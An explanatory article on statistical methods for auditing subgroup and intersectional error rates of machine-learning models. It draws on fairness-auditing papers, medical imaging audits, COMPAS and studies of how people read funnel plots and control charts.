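Spiegelhalter's target range transfers better to subgroup error rates than his other options. An auditor with a very large sample can decide in advance that a gap of, for example, one percentage point is too small to matter, and flag only groups whose rates are clearly further than that from the overall rate. Because the tolerance comes from a judgement about what matters to users, a more unequal system does not get wider limits. Unlike an equivalence test, a target range lets a small group pass when there is too little data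 to tell whether its gap exceeds the tolerance.

The auditor can still calculate and report τ. If τ is two percentage points and the overall error rate is 10%, the groups' true rates typically differ from the average by about a fifth of that average, which is useful to know even if no single group stands out.

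## Audits of machine-learning models with many small subgroups

The GSA study checked each of its 13 demographic categories separately. A system could pass all 13 checks and still fail older Black women. To detect this, an auditor has to check combinations of attributes, which researchers call intersections. The study's categories for race and ethnicity, gender, age and skin tone have 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 90 intersections, so a sample of 4,000 people would average about 44 people in each.

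### From 13 categories to 90 intersections

Checking single attributes can miss a large problem completely. This invented audit has 1,000 people in each of four groups:

| Error rate | Under 40 | 40 and over | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Men | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Both sexes | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The rates for women, men, younger people and older people all equal the overall rate, so no band would flag them. But the rates for all four intersections of sex and age differ from the overall rate by five percentage points, which is more than five standard errors.

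With 44 people in each intersection, differences like these are hard to detect. At an overall error rate of 10%, the 95% margin is 8.9 points, so the band runs from 1.1% to 18.9%. A subgroup with a true rate of 20% has a 53% chance of showing an observed rate above the band. If every subgroup has a true rate of 10%, about three or four of the 90 will still fall outside the band by chance. A Bonferroni correction for 90 subgroups prevents most of those false flags, but it raises the margin to 15.6 points. With exact limits and the same correction, a subgroup needs at least 13 errors among its 44 people, or 30%, to be flagged as high, and one with a true rate of 20% has only a 9% chance of reaching that.

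Real samples are also less even than this. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a sample of 5,000 patients from American hospital records of people with diabetes. The sample had 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of race, age and gender, eight had fewer than ten people. Auditors often leave such subgroups out or merge them into an "other" category, and may then overlook harm to the people in them.

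An auditor may also want to examine subgroups defined by only some of the attributes, such as Black women of any age and skin tone. Including these brings the total for the GSA categories to 287 subgroups, many of which are nested within others.

### Flagging only gaps above a tolerance

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, designed a method for audits of this kind. They measure a subgroup's disparity as its error rate minus a target, which can be the overall rate or a figure fixed in advance. The auditor also chooses a tolerance, and flags a subgroup only if the data show that its true disparity is larger. For each subgroup, the auditor calculates

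z = (observed disparity − tolerance)/standard error

and takes as the p-value the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The standard error comes from bootstrapping the whole sample. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure then turns the p-values into flags, which limits the false discovery rate.

In the identity check, subgroup C's error rate is 3.5 points above the overall rate, with a standard error of 1.5 points. With a tolerance of zero, C's p-value is 0.010, and an auditor who accepts a false discovery rate of 10% flags it. With a tolerance of one point, its p-value rises to 0.048, above its cut-off of 0.025, and C is not flagged because the data don't rule out a true gap of less than one point. D can't be flagged at any tolerance because its rate is below the target and the test detects only high rates.

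Benjamini and Hochberg's original proof didn't cover overlapping subgroups. Cherian and Candès prove that the limit on the share of false flags holds for them in large samples, provided that each result is simply right or wrong and the auditor knows the target in advance. When the target is an overall rate estimated from the same data, they rely on experiments instead. They sampled repeatedly from Californian census records to audit models that predicted income, and the share of false flags stayed well below the 10% they had allowed. Because the proof depends on large samples, it offers little protection for a subgroup of six people.

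The main example is COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants for risk of reoffending. The data cover 6,781 people. A false positive is someone COMPAS rated high-risk who did not reoffend within two years. The researchers looked for combinations of race, sex and age with a false positive rate more than five points above the average, and set the false discovery rate at 10%. The number of subgroups is 48 in the text but 58 in a caption.

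The new audit flagged nearly every subgroup of people under 25. The best-known earlier analysis compared defendants by race and found more false positives among African-American defendants than among white ones. The new audit traced much of that disparity to younger African-American defendants, and also found high false-positive rates among young people of other races. But the number of flags overstates the number of separate findings, because subgroups overlap. Young women and young white women, for example, are subgroups that share many of the same people, so one pattern can produce many flags.

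The same paper gives a method for certifying that subgroups perform adequately. Because a false certificate does more harm than a false flag, this method controls the chance of even one mistake. Cherian and Candès considered and rejected using one constant margin for every subgroup, much like Schuckers and colleagues' M. Such a margin is too wide for most subgroups, and the bootstrap can't estimate it accurately when some subgroups are tiny.

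Their margin instead shrinks with the square root of the subgroup's size, as in a funnel plot, for subgroups above a minimum size that the auditor chooses. They set the minimum at 1% of the sample, which would be 40 people out of 4,000. Below the minimum, the margin grows much faster as subgroups get smaller, so a subgroup of 20 gets a margin four times as wide as a subgroup of 40, instead of 1.4 times. Very small subgroups can therefore stay in the audit without widening the other subgroups' margins, but the auditor will learn almost nothing about them.

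### Recent audits of medical images

Sutariya and Petersen (2025) present *meval*, free software for checking medical imaging models on subgroups defined by combinations of attributes. The user sets a minimum subgroup size and a maximum number of attributes to combine. For each subgroup, the software runs a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often a gap as large as the real one appears. It then applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This correction controls the family-wise error rate at the same level as Bonferroni and sometimes flags more subgroups.

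*meval* can miss a subgroup's unusual error rate because it compares the subgroup only with people who differ from it on every attribute that defines it. In the invented audit above, it would compare women under 40 with men of 40 and over, leaving out older women and younger men. It would find a 15% error rate in both groups and report no difference. Comparing the younger women with everyone else would show a gap of 6.7 points.

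Sutariya and Petersen tried the software on two models. The first classified skin lesions as malignant or benign, and its accuracy differed significantly between subgroups, mainly because some subgroups had a higher proportion of malignant lesions. For example, a hypothetical model that correctly classifies 60% of malignant lesions and 95% of benign ones has an error rate of 5.7% when 2% of lesions are malignant, but 12% when 20% of them are malignant.

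The second model read chest X-rays, and its test set had 1,757 images chosen to represent five racial groups. The groups differed in how often the model correctly recognised that an image did not belong in its "no finding" category. The software found no significant differences in AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, for either model. For the chest X-rays, this suggests that the model ranked patients about equally well in each group and that a single decision threshold produced different kinds of error across the groups, although the test set was fairly small. If so, changing the threshold might help more than retraining the model.

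In a much larger audit, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect enlarged hearts and tested it on 22,281 chest X-rays. They compared each subgroup with everyone else and applied a Bonferroni correction, which amounts to using a band with the part-of-the-whole correction. They did this for 17 subgroups taken from the records, such as women, Black patients or X-rays taken from the side, and for 15 that a clustering program found.

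| | Subgroups from records | Subgroups from clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Number of subgroups | 17 | 15 |
| Range of accuracy | 80% to 94% | 61% to 92% |
| Significant difference in accuracy | 8 | 11 |
| Significant difference in sensitivity | 6 | 7 |

The abstract gives the top of the last range as 90%. Sensitivity is the share of enlarged hearts the model detected, and specificity is the share of normal hearts it correctly cleared. Accuracy was 83% for Black patients and 87% overall, but the model detected 60% of Black patients' enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall. The lower accuracy came from more false alarms. An auditor who flagged only low accuracy would not know that the model missed a smaller share of these patients' enlarged hearts.

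Bissoto and colleagues conclude that clustering reveals disparities that don't show up in the usual records. It does, but the worst subgroup's 61% accuracy is less surprising than it looks. The clustering program used the model's own predictions, and this subgroup consists almost entirely of images that the model labelled positive. When nearly every image is labelled positive, sensitivity is close to 100% and specificity close to 0% (here 98% and 2%), and accuracy is close to the share of images that really are positive. The subgroup is useful as a warning that about four in ten of these positive results are wrong, but it doesn't identify a type of patient.

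The same problem affects a more extreme result. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues had earlier applied the method to skin lesions in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* and found a subgroup of 738 images with 5% accuracy. Only 17 of those lesions were malignant, so the model must have labelled at least 680 benign lesions as malignant.

Another, more informative chest X-ray cluster had an accuracy of 76% and included many images showing pacemakers. Retraining the model to do better on this cluster raised its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on pacemaker images from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels. An accuracy of 70% on that many images has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the improvement needs confirming.

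### Why subgroups found by searching need fresh data

A search for subgroups with unusual error rates will pick out some that look unusual only by chance. Suppose a system has a true error rate of 10% in each of 90 intersections, and each intersection contains 44 people. The worst intersection will typically show about ten errors, or 23%. Ten or more errors in a subgroup chosen in advance would be strong evidence of a higher true rate, because a 10% rate produces that many only about 1% of the time, but such a count is ordinary for the worst of 90. A new sample of 44 people from the same subgroup would contain four or five errors on average.

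If the auditor listed all 90 subgroups beforehand, a Bonferroni correction accounts for the 90 comparisons. But an auditor who searches for subgroups usually makes many more comparisons than the report mentions. In one of Cherian and Candès's examples, 51 possible cut-points on a single variable define 1,275 intervals. An auditor who tries every age range and then tests only the worst one has made all those comparisons, even if the report mentions just one. For the same reason, Sutariya and Petersen warn against choosing what to test after seeing the results.

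*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) describes an "unfairness tree" for finding groups of patients whose risks a model predicts as too high or too low. At each step, the program tests whether the gap between predictions and outcomes varies with age, sex or any other recorded characteristic, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of characteristics. If any result is significant, it splits the patients on the characteristic with the smallest p-value and repeats the process in each part; otherwise it stops.

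The tree was tested in 500 simulations for each combination of settings. With 1,000 patients and no real differences, it made at least one split in 4.8% of simulations, close to the intended 5%. It made a split in 94% of simulations when the model's errors were large. When the errors were small, it identified the characteristics responsible only 6% of the time. Once the tree has made one correct split, the 5% limit no longer covers all later splits.

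Neher and Wolfson applied the method to 30,510 heart attack patients from a trial in the early 1990s. They used 20% of the data to fit six models of the risk of death within 30 days, 60% to search for subgroups and the last 20% to check them. All six models performed similarly overall. For one model, the tree found 5,013 patients outside the United States for whom the predicted risk was too low, and 5,993 American patients for whom it was too high. The subgroups' gaps in the search data correlated strongly with their gaps in the held-out data, most reliably when the subgroups had at least 50 patients. Neher and Wolfson still describe the gaps in the search data as exploratory, because the search selected subgroups with large gaps.

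Fresh data solve the problem because the auditor did not use them to choose the subgroup. The auditor has to correct only for the subgroups carried forward, however many the search considered. Cherian and Candès recommend splitting the sample, searching one half and testing in the other. Halving the sample need not widen the margin. If an auditor splits the sample of 4,000 and carries three intersections forward, each will have about 22 people in the second half, and the Bonferroni margin for three tests is 15.3 points, compared with 15.6 for testing all 90 on the full sample. The main drawback is that the search in the first half may miss the right subgroup.

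An auditor with too little data to split in half can use limits that hold for every subgroup the search might have chosen. Cherian and Candès's certification bounds do this, even if the auditor picks the subgroup after seeing the results. In their simulations, bounds designed to hold for all subgroups at once 90% of the time did so 82% to 84% of the time with samples of 100 and 88% to 91% with samples of 1,600. The bounds were therefore slightly too narrow for small samples, where an auditor would most want to avoid splitting the data.

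### Estimating rates instead of flagging subgroups

An auditor with 90 small subgroups may get more from estimating each one's error rate than from trying to decide which to flag. A subgroup's own rate is a poor estimate when it comes from 44 people. Moving it towards the overall rate usually makes it more accurate, and statisticians call this shrinkage. A simple version is

estimate = overall rate + w × (subgroup's rate − overall rate)

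with w = τ²/(τ² + s²). Here s is the subgroup's standard error, and τ measures how much the true rates vary between subgroups, as it did for hospitals. If τ is two percentage points in the identity check, the results are:

| Subgroup | Observed rate | Standard error | w | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.0% | 4.2 points | 0.18 | 11.1% |
| B | 6.0% | 3.0 points | 0.31 | 8.8% |
| C | 13.5% | 1.5 points | 0.64 | 12.2% |
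| D | 9.2% | 0.75 points | 0.88 | 9.3% |

C now has the highest estimate instead of A, because C's rate comes from eight times as many people.

Herlihy and colleagues' structured regression also uses the links between subgroups. It treats the error rate of Hispanic women over 80 as a sum of effects for being Hispanic, female and over 80, plus an extra effect for that combination. The first three can be estimated from many more than six people. A penalty keeps all the effects small unless the data clearly support them. The method returns each subgroup's own rate if there is no penalty, and the same rate for every subgroup if the penalty is very large. It uses the penalty in between that best predicts held-out data.

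They treated the full data on 73,988 hospital admissions as the truth and compared it with estimates from samples of 5,000. Structured regression was substantially more accurate than each subgroup's own rate, especially for subgroups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two simpler shrinkage methods, one of them close to the formula above, were almost as accurate, so most of the gain seems to come from shrinkage itself. The regression's advantage over them is that it also provides confidence intervals and can test where the differences come from.

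One such test checks whether the separate effects of a subgroup's attributes are enough to explain its error rate, or whether their combination has an extra effect. Herlihy and colleagues applied it to five commercial speech recognition systems, using 4,282 audio clips from Black and white men and women. When they treated every clip as independent, they found strong evidence of an extra effect for particular combinations of race and gender. But the clips came from only 105 speakers, and when they averaged each speaker's results first, separate effects of race and gender were enough to explain the data.

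*SureMap* also draws on results from other organisations that use the same model. A bank with few older customers could use another bank's results for older customers, and would need only the subgroup averages and counts, not individual records. The method estimates how much the rates vary with each attribute and each combination of attributes, and chooses the amount of shrinkage that minimises its estimated error.

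In one test, a model trained in California predicted whether people in 50 other states and territories earned more than $50,000. With a tenth of the data, *SureMap* typically halved the average error of the subgroup estimates and improved them in all but two places. For a speech recognition model tested on 20 collections of recordings, *SureMap* cut the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5 in every collection. Data from one other organisation were enough to improve on methods that used no outside data. Most of the gain came from the overall rate and the separate attributes, and adding the effects of pairs of attributes did not improve the estimates further.

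These gains are averages over all subgroups, and shrinkage can make the estimate for the most unusual subgroup worse. For example, an intersection of 44 people might have a true error rate of 20% in a system where the overall rate is 10% and τ is two points. The formula gives w = 0.16, so the shrunken estimate will be 11.6% on average. The subgroup's observed rate would typically be wrong by six points in either direction, but the shrunken estimate is about 8.4 points too low nearly every time. For a subgroup whose true rate is 10%, shrinkage reduces the typical error from 4.5 points to 0.7. If 89 of the 90 subgroups are like that, shrinkage greatly improves average accuracy but almost hides the one real problem.

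*SureMap* acknowledges that its estimates are biased towards less disparity and could make a system look fairer than it is, and it advises auditors to look at confidence intervals as well. Herlihy and colleagues give a good example of how to read them. They found no detectable variation between subgroups in how often their hospital model missed patients who were later readmitted, but they called the result inconclusive because the intervals were so wide.

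An auditor who wants to flag subgroups should also not compare shrunken estimates with ordinary control limits, because those limits allow for the full sampling error of a subgroup's own rate, and shrinkage has removed most of that error. In the example above, the intersection would need an observed error rate of 64% for its shrunken estimate to fall outside a 95% band.

### What an unequal error rate can mean

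A correct flag is not proof of a faulty model, because one group may simply contain more borderline cases. Suppose a model predicts whether patients will return to hospital, and the available information can only separate patients with a 5% risk from patients with a 40% risk. The best prediction for both is that they won't return, because this is right more often than not. Two groups with different mixes of patients then have different error rates:

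| | Patients at 5% risk | Patients at 40% risk | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 90% | 10% | 8.5% |
| Group 2 | 50% | 50% | 22.5% |

With enough patients, a band around the overall rate would flag Group 2, even though the model treats patients with equal risk the same way and no other model could do better with this information.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* describes other differences between groups that can make even the best possible model perform unequally. For instance, the same characteristics may imply different risks in different groups, or a disease may be more common or produce different symptoms in one group.

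Equal error rates can be just as misleading. Suppose Group 2's error rate were also 8.5%, but its records included a test result that would have allowed a better model to reach 3%. No band would flag the group, although most of its errors were avoidable. Mistakes in the data can also hide a model's errors. If doctors have missed a disease in many women, the records list those women as healthy, and a model that repeats the mistake is marked correct. An auditor who has only those records needs outside knowledge of how the mistakes arose to detect this.

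The same caution applies to the COMPAS flags. Cherian and Candès found that people under 25 who did not reoffend were more likely than average to have been rated high-risk, but also that a high-risk rating tended to be right more often for young men than for white defendants as a whole. Both can happen if a larger share of young men reoffend, since an accurate tool will then rate more of them as high-risk, including some who never reoffend. The flags correctly identify a group with a higher false positive rate, but they don't show that COMPAS overestimates its members' risk.

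The paper on interpreting these evaluations recommends that auditors state their assumptions about what causes group differences and add a controlled comparison to the usual one. For the controlled comparison, they reweight the whole population to match the subgroup on a chosen variable, then subtract the reweighted error rate from the subgroup's own. In the hospital example, the auditor would reweight everyone so that half were at 5% risk and half at 40%. The population's error rate would then be 22.5%, the same as Group 2's, leaving no gap.

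Analysts can match patients on their characteristics, the true outcome or the model's score, depending on the question. If a gap between groups remains after matching on the characteristics that the model uses, group membership may contain information about the outcome that the model lacks. In the paper's test on American census data, matching on characteristics largely removed the differences between racial and ethnic groups in the accuracy of income predictions. It generally did not remove them for predictions of who had public health insurance, and giving the model each person's race and ethnicity improved those predictions for nearly every group.

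A model can still be at fault when the gap disappears after matching. A model that ignores group membership but predicts badly for everyone with certain characteristics can pass this test, even if most of those people belong to one group. It may have had too few examples of such people to learn from, which a developer could correct. Matching is also uninformative when two groups have hardly any characteristics in common, because the characteristics then identify the group and can account for any difference.

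## Experiments on how people read rankings and control limits

A correctly calculated band is useful only if readers make better decisions with it than with a plain list of rates. Researchers have tested this mainly with hospital data, by giving some readers a ranking and others the same results with control limits.

### Decisions by managers and clinicians

*A randomised controlled trial of league tables and control charts* (Marshall, Mohammed and Rouse, 2004) compared the two displays as aids to health-service decisions. Lenz and Oberski cite the trial as evidence that control charts lead to better decisions about following up unusual results.

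A later Swedish trial, reported in *A randomized comparison between league tables and funnel plots* (Anell, Hagberg and colleagues, 2017), found that limits also have a drawback. Each of 221 administrative and clinical decision-makers saw either league tables or funnel plots for four measures of cancer care, with 12 to 16 hospitals per measure. For each hospital, they could suggest doing nothing, asking for more information or intervening. People with league tables suggested some action 44% of the time, compared with 21% for those with funnel plots.

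Readers chose more appropriate actions on average with funnel plots, but they also more often failed to act when they should have. Greater caution could produce part of this pattern. If three of 14 hospitals need attention, someone who never suggests action is right about 11 of the 14 (79%) but misses all three that need it. A better average score therefore doesn't prove that readers became better at distinguishing hospitals that need attention from those that don't.

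In two experiments reported in *The use of Control Charts by Laypeople and Hospital Decision-Makers* (Schmidtke, Watson and Vlaev, 2017), laypeople and hospital staff identified outlying results more accurately when the chart had control limits. This held for comparisons between hospitals and for changes over time. But participants had only limited success in using this information to decide where to go for treatment or whether to investigate. A chart probably needs a sentence beside it explaining what should happen when a result falls outside the limits.

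### How lay readers use the lines

Rakow, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The pros and cons of funnel plots*, showed 172 laypeople plots of surgical results at hospitals with different caseloads. Participants answered factual questions about the plots and chose the hospitals they would prefer. Most answered the factual questions well. Accuracy was lower among people with low numeracy and on questions whose wording didn't match the plot, such as a question about deaths beside a plot of survival rates. An auditor could cause the same confusion by describing a system's accuracy beside a chart of its error rates.

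When choosing a hospital, participants sensibly considered both its results and its caseload, but the reference lines also led them to distinguish between hospitals with similar results. The same could easily happen with subgroups. In the identity check, a subgroup of 400 with 51 errors is inside the simple 95% limits, while one with 52 errors is outside and gets flagged, even though there is practically no difference between them. Rakow and colleagues concluded that funnel plots communicate risk well but are less suitable for individual treatment choices without changes to the design. This fits Goldstein and Spiegelhalter's objection to using the average as the standard.

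*Comparing What to What, on What Scale* (2018) reports three experiments with data on children's heart surgery in the UK. Each hospital's survival rate appeared with a range predicted from the kinds of patients it treated. The experiments varied whether participants saw percentages or a ratio of predicted and observed rates, and whether they saw one hospital or all of them. People seemed to judge some hospitals too harshly because they used a ratio of 1 or the other hospitals as a standard.

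The result for ratios is a warning for audits that divide each subgroup's error rate by the overall rate. Even if a system treats everyone alike, about half of the subgroups will usually have a ratio above 1, and readers may treat all of them as failures. The result for other hospitals applies less well to these audits. Comparing those hospitals directly was a mistake because they treated different patients, but the purpose of a subgroup audit is to compare subgroups.

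### Three displays of the same four subgroups

The table shows the identity check as a ranking, with a separate confidence interval for each subgroup, and with the simple 95% band around the overall rate of 10%.

| Rank, highest error rate first | Error rate | Subgroup's own 95% interval | 95% band around 10% | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Subgroup A (50 people) | 16.0% | 5.8% to 26.2% | 1.7% to 18.3% | No |
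| 2. Subgroup C (400 people) | 13.5% | 10.2% to 16.8% | 7.1% to 12.9% | Yes |
| 3. Subgroup D (1,600 people) | 9.2% | 7.8% to 10.6% | 8.5% to 11.5% | No |
| 4. Subgroup B (100 people) | 6.0% | 1.3% to 10.7% | 4.1% to 15.9% | No |

Someone who sees only the ranking will probably investigate A before C, although the evidence of a problem is stronger for C. The review *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* notes that rankings can also exaggerate differences between providers.

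The confidence intervals show how uncertain A's rate is, but because all four overlap, a reader may wrongly conclude that the subgroups don't differ. C's rate is 4.3 points above D's, and a 95% interval for that difference, 0.7 to 7.9 points, excludes zero.

Overlap is misleading because it uses the wrong standard for the gap. If the two standard errors are s₁ and s₂, the intervals stop overlapping only when the gap is larger than

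1.96 × (s₁ + s₂)

but the difference is already statistically significant at the 5% level when the gap is larger than

1.96 × √(s₁² + s₂²)

The second threshold is always smaller, for the same reason that the longest side of a right-angled triangle is shorter than the other two sides combined. For C and D, the thresholds are 4.8 and 3.6 points, and the observed gap lies between them. When the standard errors are equal, waiting for the intervals to separate requires a gap 41% larger than necessary.

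With many subgroups, the same rule is too strict, because chance alone often produces intervals that don't overlap. A 2019 NIST report plotted a 95% interval for each demographic group but gave no method for deciding whether an algorithm was fair. Discussing that report, Schuckers and colleagues point out that calling an algorithm fair if all the intervals overlapped would not fully deal with differences that arise by chance. In a new calculation for subgroups of equal size with the same true rate, the intervals for two subgroups fail to overlap about 0.6% of the time, which makes the rule too lenient. With five subgroups, at least one pair fails to overlap about 4% of the time. With 20, this happens about 38% of the time, which makes the rule far too strict.

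Even a single confidence interval is hard to interpret. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, describes a test in which Hoekstra and colleagues gave 562 Dutch students and researchers six false statements about a confidence interval. Only about 2% recognised all six as false, and more experienced people did no better. That standard is demanding, but someone guessing on every statement would meet it 1.6% of the time.

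A narrow interval can also make an effect look more important than it is. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) compared confidence intervals, which show uncertainty about an average, with prediction intervals, which show how much individual outcomes vary. People who saw confidence intervals overestimated a treatment's effect and were willing to pay more for it. Readers of an audit might make the same mistake about a trivial gap in a very large subgroup. Giving the rates as errors per 100 people would help them judge its size.

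The band draws attention to C, which is the best place to start. The main danger is that readers will treat every subgroup inside the band as equal, as some news reports did with Marmot and Badger. A is inside the band, but its own interval shows that its true error rate could be double the overall rate.

### How often reports show chance variation

Many readers receive reports that don't include control limits. Schmidtke, Poots and colleagues (2017), in *Considering chance in quality and safety performance measures*, examined board papers from 30 randomly chosen English hospital trusts, dated between May 2013 and April 2014. Of the 589 charts about quality and safety, 88 (15%) showed chance variation, 72 with control limits and 16 with error bars. The figure in the abstract is 6% because its denominator is all 1,488 charts, including those on subjects such as finance and staffing. Thirteen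 of the 30 board papers had no quality or safety chart that showed chance variation.

Only six of the 72 control charts stated where the limits were. On the others, a board member couldn't tell how often a stable process would cross the limits by chance. Of the 32 control charts that compared groups, 16 were funnel plots. The other 16 came from one trust's board paper and used straight limits to compare infection rates between hospitals. Straight limits are reasonable for hospitals of similar size, but otherwise, like a single margin, they fail to account for differences in size.

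To show the effect of control limits, the researchers redrew one trust's chart of monthly readmissions with limits at three standard deviations. A peak in December had stood out in the original, but the new chart showed it was within the range of chance, and a low figure in May became more noticeable. The researchers couldn't give a similar example of a funnel plot because the board papers left out the sample sizes. If an audit publishes subgroup error rates without the number of attempts, its readers can't draw a funnel plot either.

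Training may lead hospitals to use more control charts, but the evidence is mixed. *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions* (Kudrna, Bird and colleagues, 2022) studied 20 hospitals, some of which had taken part in training sessions lasting less than a day and a half. Control charts rose from 7% to 21% of all charts in the trained hospitals' board papers, and from 0.6% to 1.2% in the others. The hospitals were not randomly assigned, and the trained ones already used more control charts. Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues (2024) later reported a randomised trial, *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention*, in which use increased in both the trained and untrained groups. They suggest that the practice was spreading across England anyway, or that the untrained hospitals had picked it up from the training programme. They also call for research on whether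 using the charts improves quality and safety.

### The case for a simple display

Schuckers and colleagues proposed a single margin largely because it is easier to explain, and also because people already use the term "margin of error". An auditor can give decision-makers one overall rate and one number to add and subtract, and anyone can then check each subgroup's rate against the resulting range. Schuckers and colleagues' 2022 paper doesn't test whether readers understand the single margin better than size-dependent limits.

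Some evidence suggests that the public can use a margin of error. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* describes randomised trials in which adults in Norway and the United States read about a public health study. Showing the margin of error made them more likely to choose the answer that best fitted the results, which was that the measure studied might reduce the chance of COVID a little but might also increase it a little. Other kinds of uncertainty were harder to convey. Only 14% of the Norwegian participants and 31% of the American ones understood how certain the evidence was about important harms.

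The newest experiment also supports simpler displays. Bernet, Flückiger and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of a new design solution*, studied how Swiss hospitals present their results on falls and pressure ulcers. The existing chart gave each hospital a 95% confidence interval and a line for the average. Users often asked the helpdesk about the intervals, how to identify outliers and what a hospital's rank meant. The researchers developed a new design with an overview of all the hospitals and a separate display of each hospital's details.

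Of 611 hospital directors, quality managers and other likely users invited to an online trial, 200 completed it. The 106 who saw the new chart design understood the main messages better than the 94 who saw the old one, and found their chart easier to use. The new design changed several things at once, so the trial doesn't show which change helped. Those who took part may also have been more interested in such charts than those who didn't. Many participants had probably seen the old design before, which makes the difficulty people had with it more striking.

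These findings support a simple display, but that doesn't require using a single margin for every subgroup. An auditor can calculate limits that depend on subgroup size, put them in an appendix, and show only the conclusions in the main table. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a similar approach by the Society of Thoracic Surgeons in the United States, whose star ratings turn adjusted results and their confidence intervals into a few categories. For the identity check, the auditor could write that the system rejected C's members more often than chance would easily explain, and that A's rate was higher but came from too few people to judge. This is as easy to understand as a single margin, without losing power for large subgroups or giving the impression that A has passed.

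### From hospitals to model error rates

None of these experiments asked people to read a table of a model's error rates. Some of the findings probably carry over, because they depend on how the display works. For example, a line on a chart can make a small difference between subgroups look bigger as easily as it can a small difference between hospitals.

Few people have strong views about which of 14 hospitals will have the worst cancer care, but many expect a face recognition system to fail some racial groups more often than others. They might dismiss a flag that contradicts this expectation, or treat a small gap as proof if it fits. Buyers of identity checks have probably also seen fewer control charts than the Swiss hospital managers had.

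Funnel-plot readers tend to miss cases that needed action, and this is a greater concern in an audit of an identity check than in hospital regulation. A regulator who overlooks a hospital one year can examine it again the next, but a buyer may decide on an identity check once and then use it for years.

Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by inventing audit results with known true error rates and randomly assigning buyers to see a ranking, separate intervals, a single margin or a table of written conclusions. They could then ask the buyers which subgroups they would investigate, and count the false alarms and missed problems. Repeating the test with neutral labels in place of race and gender would show how much the buyers' expectations affected their choices.
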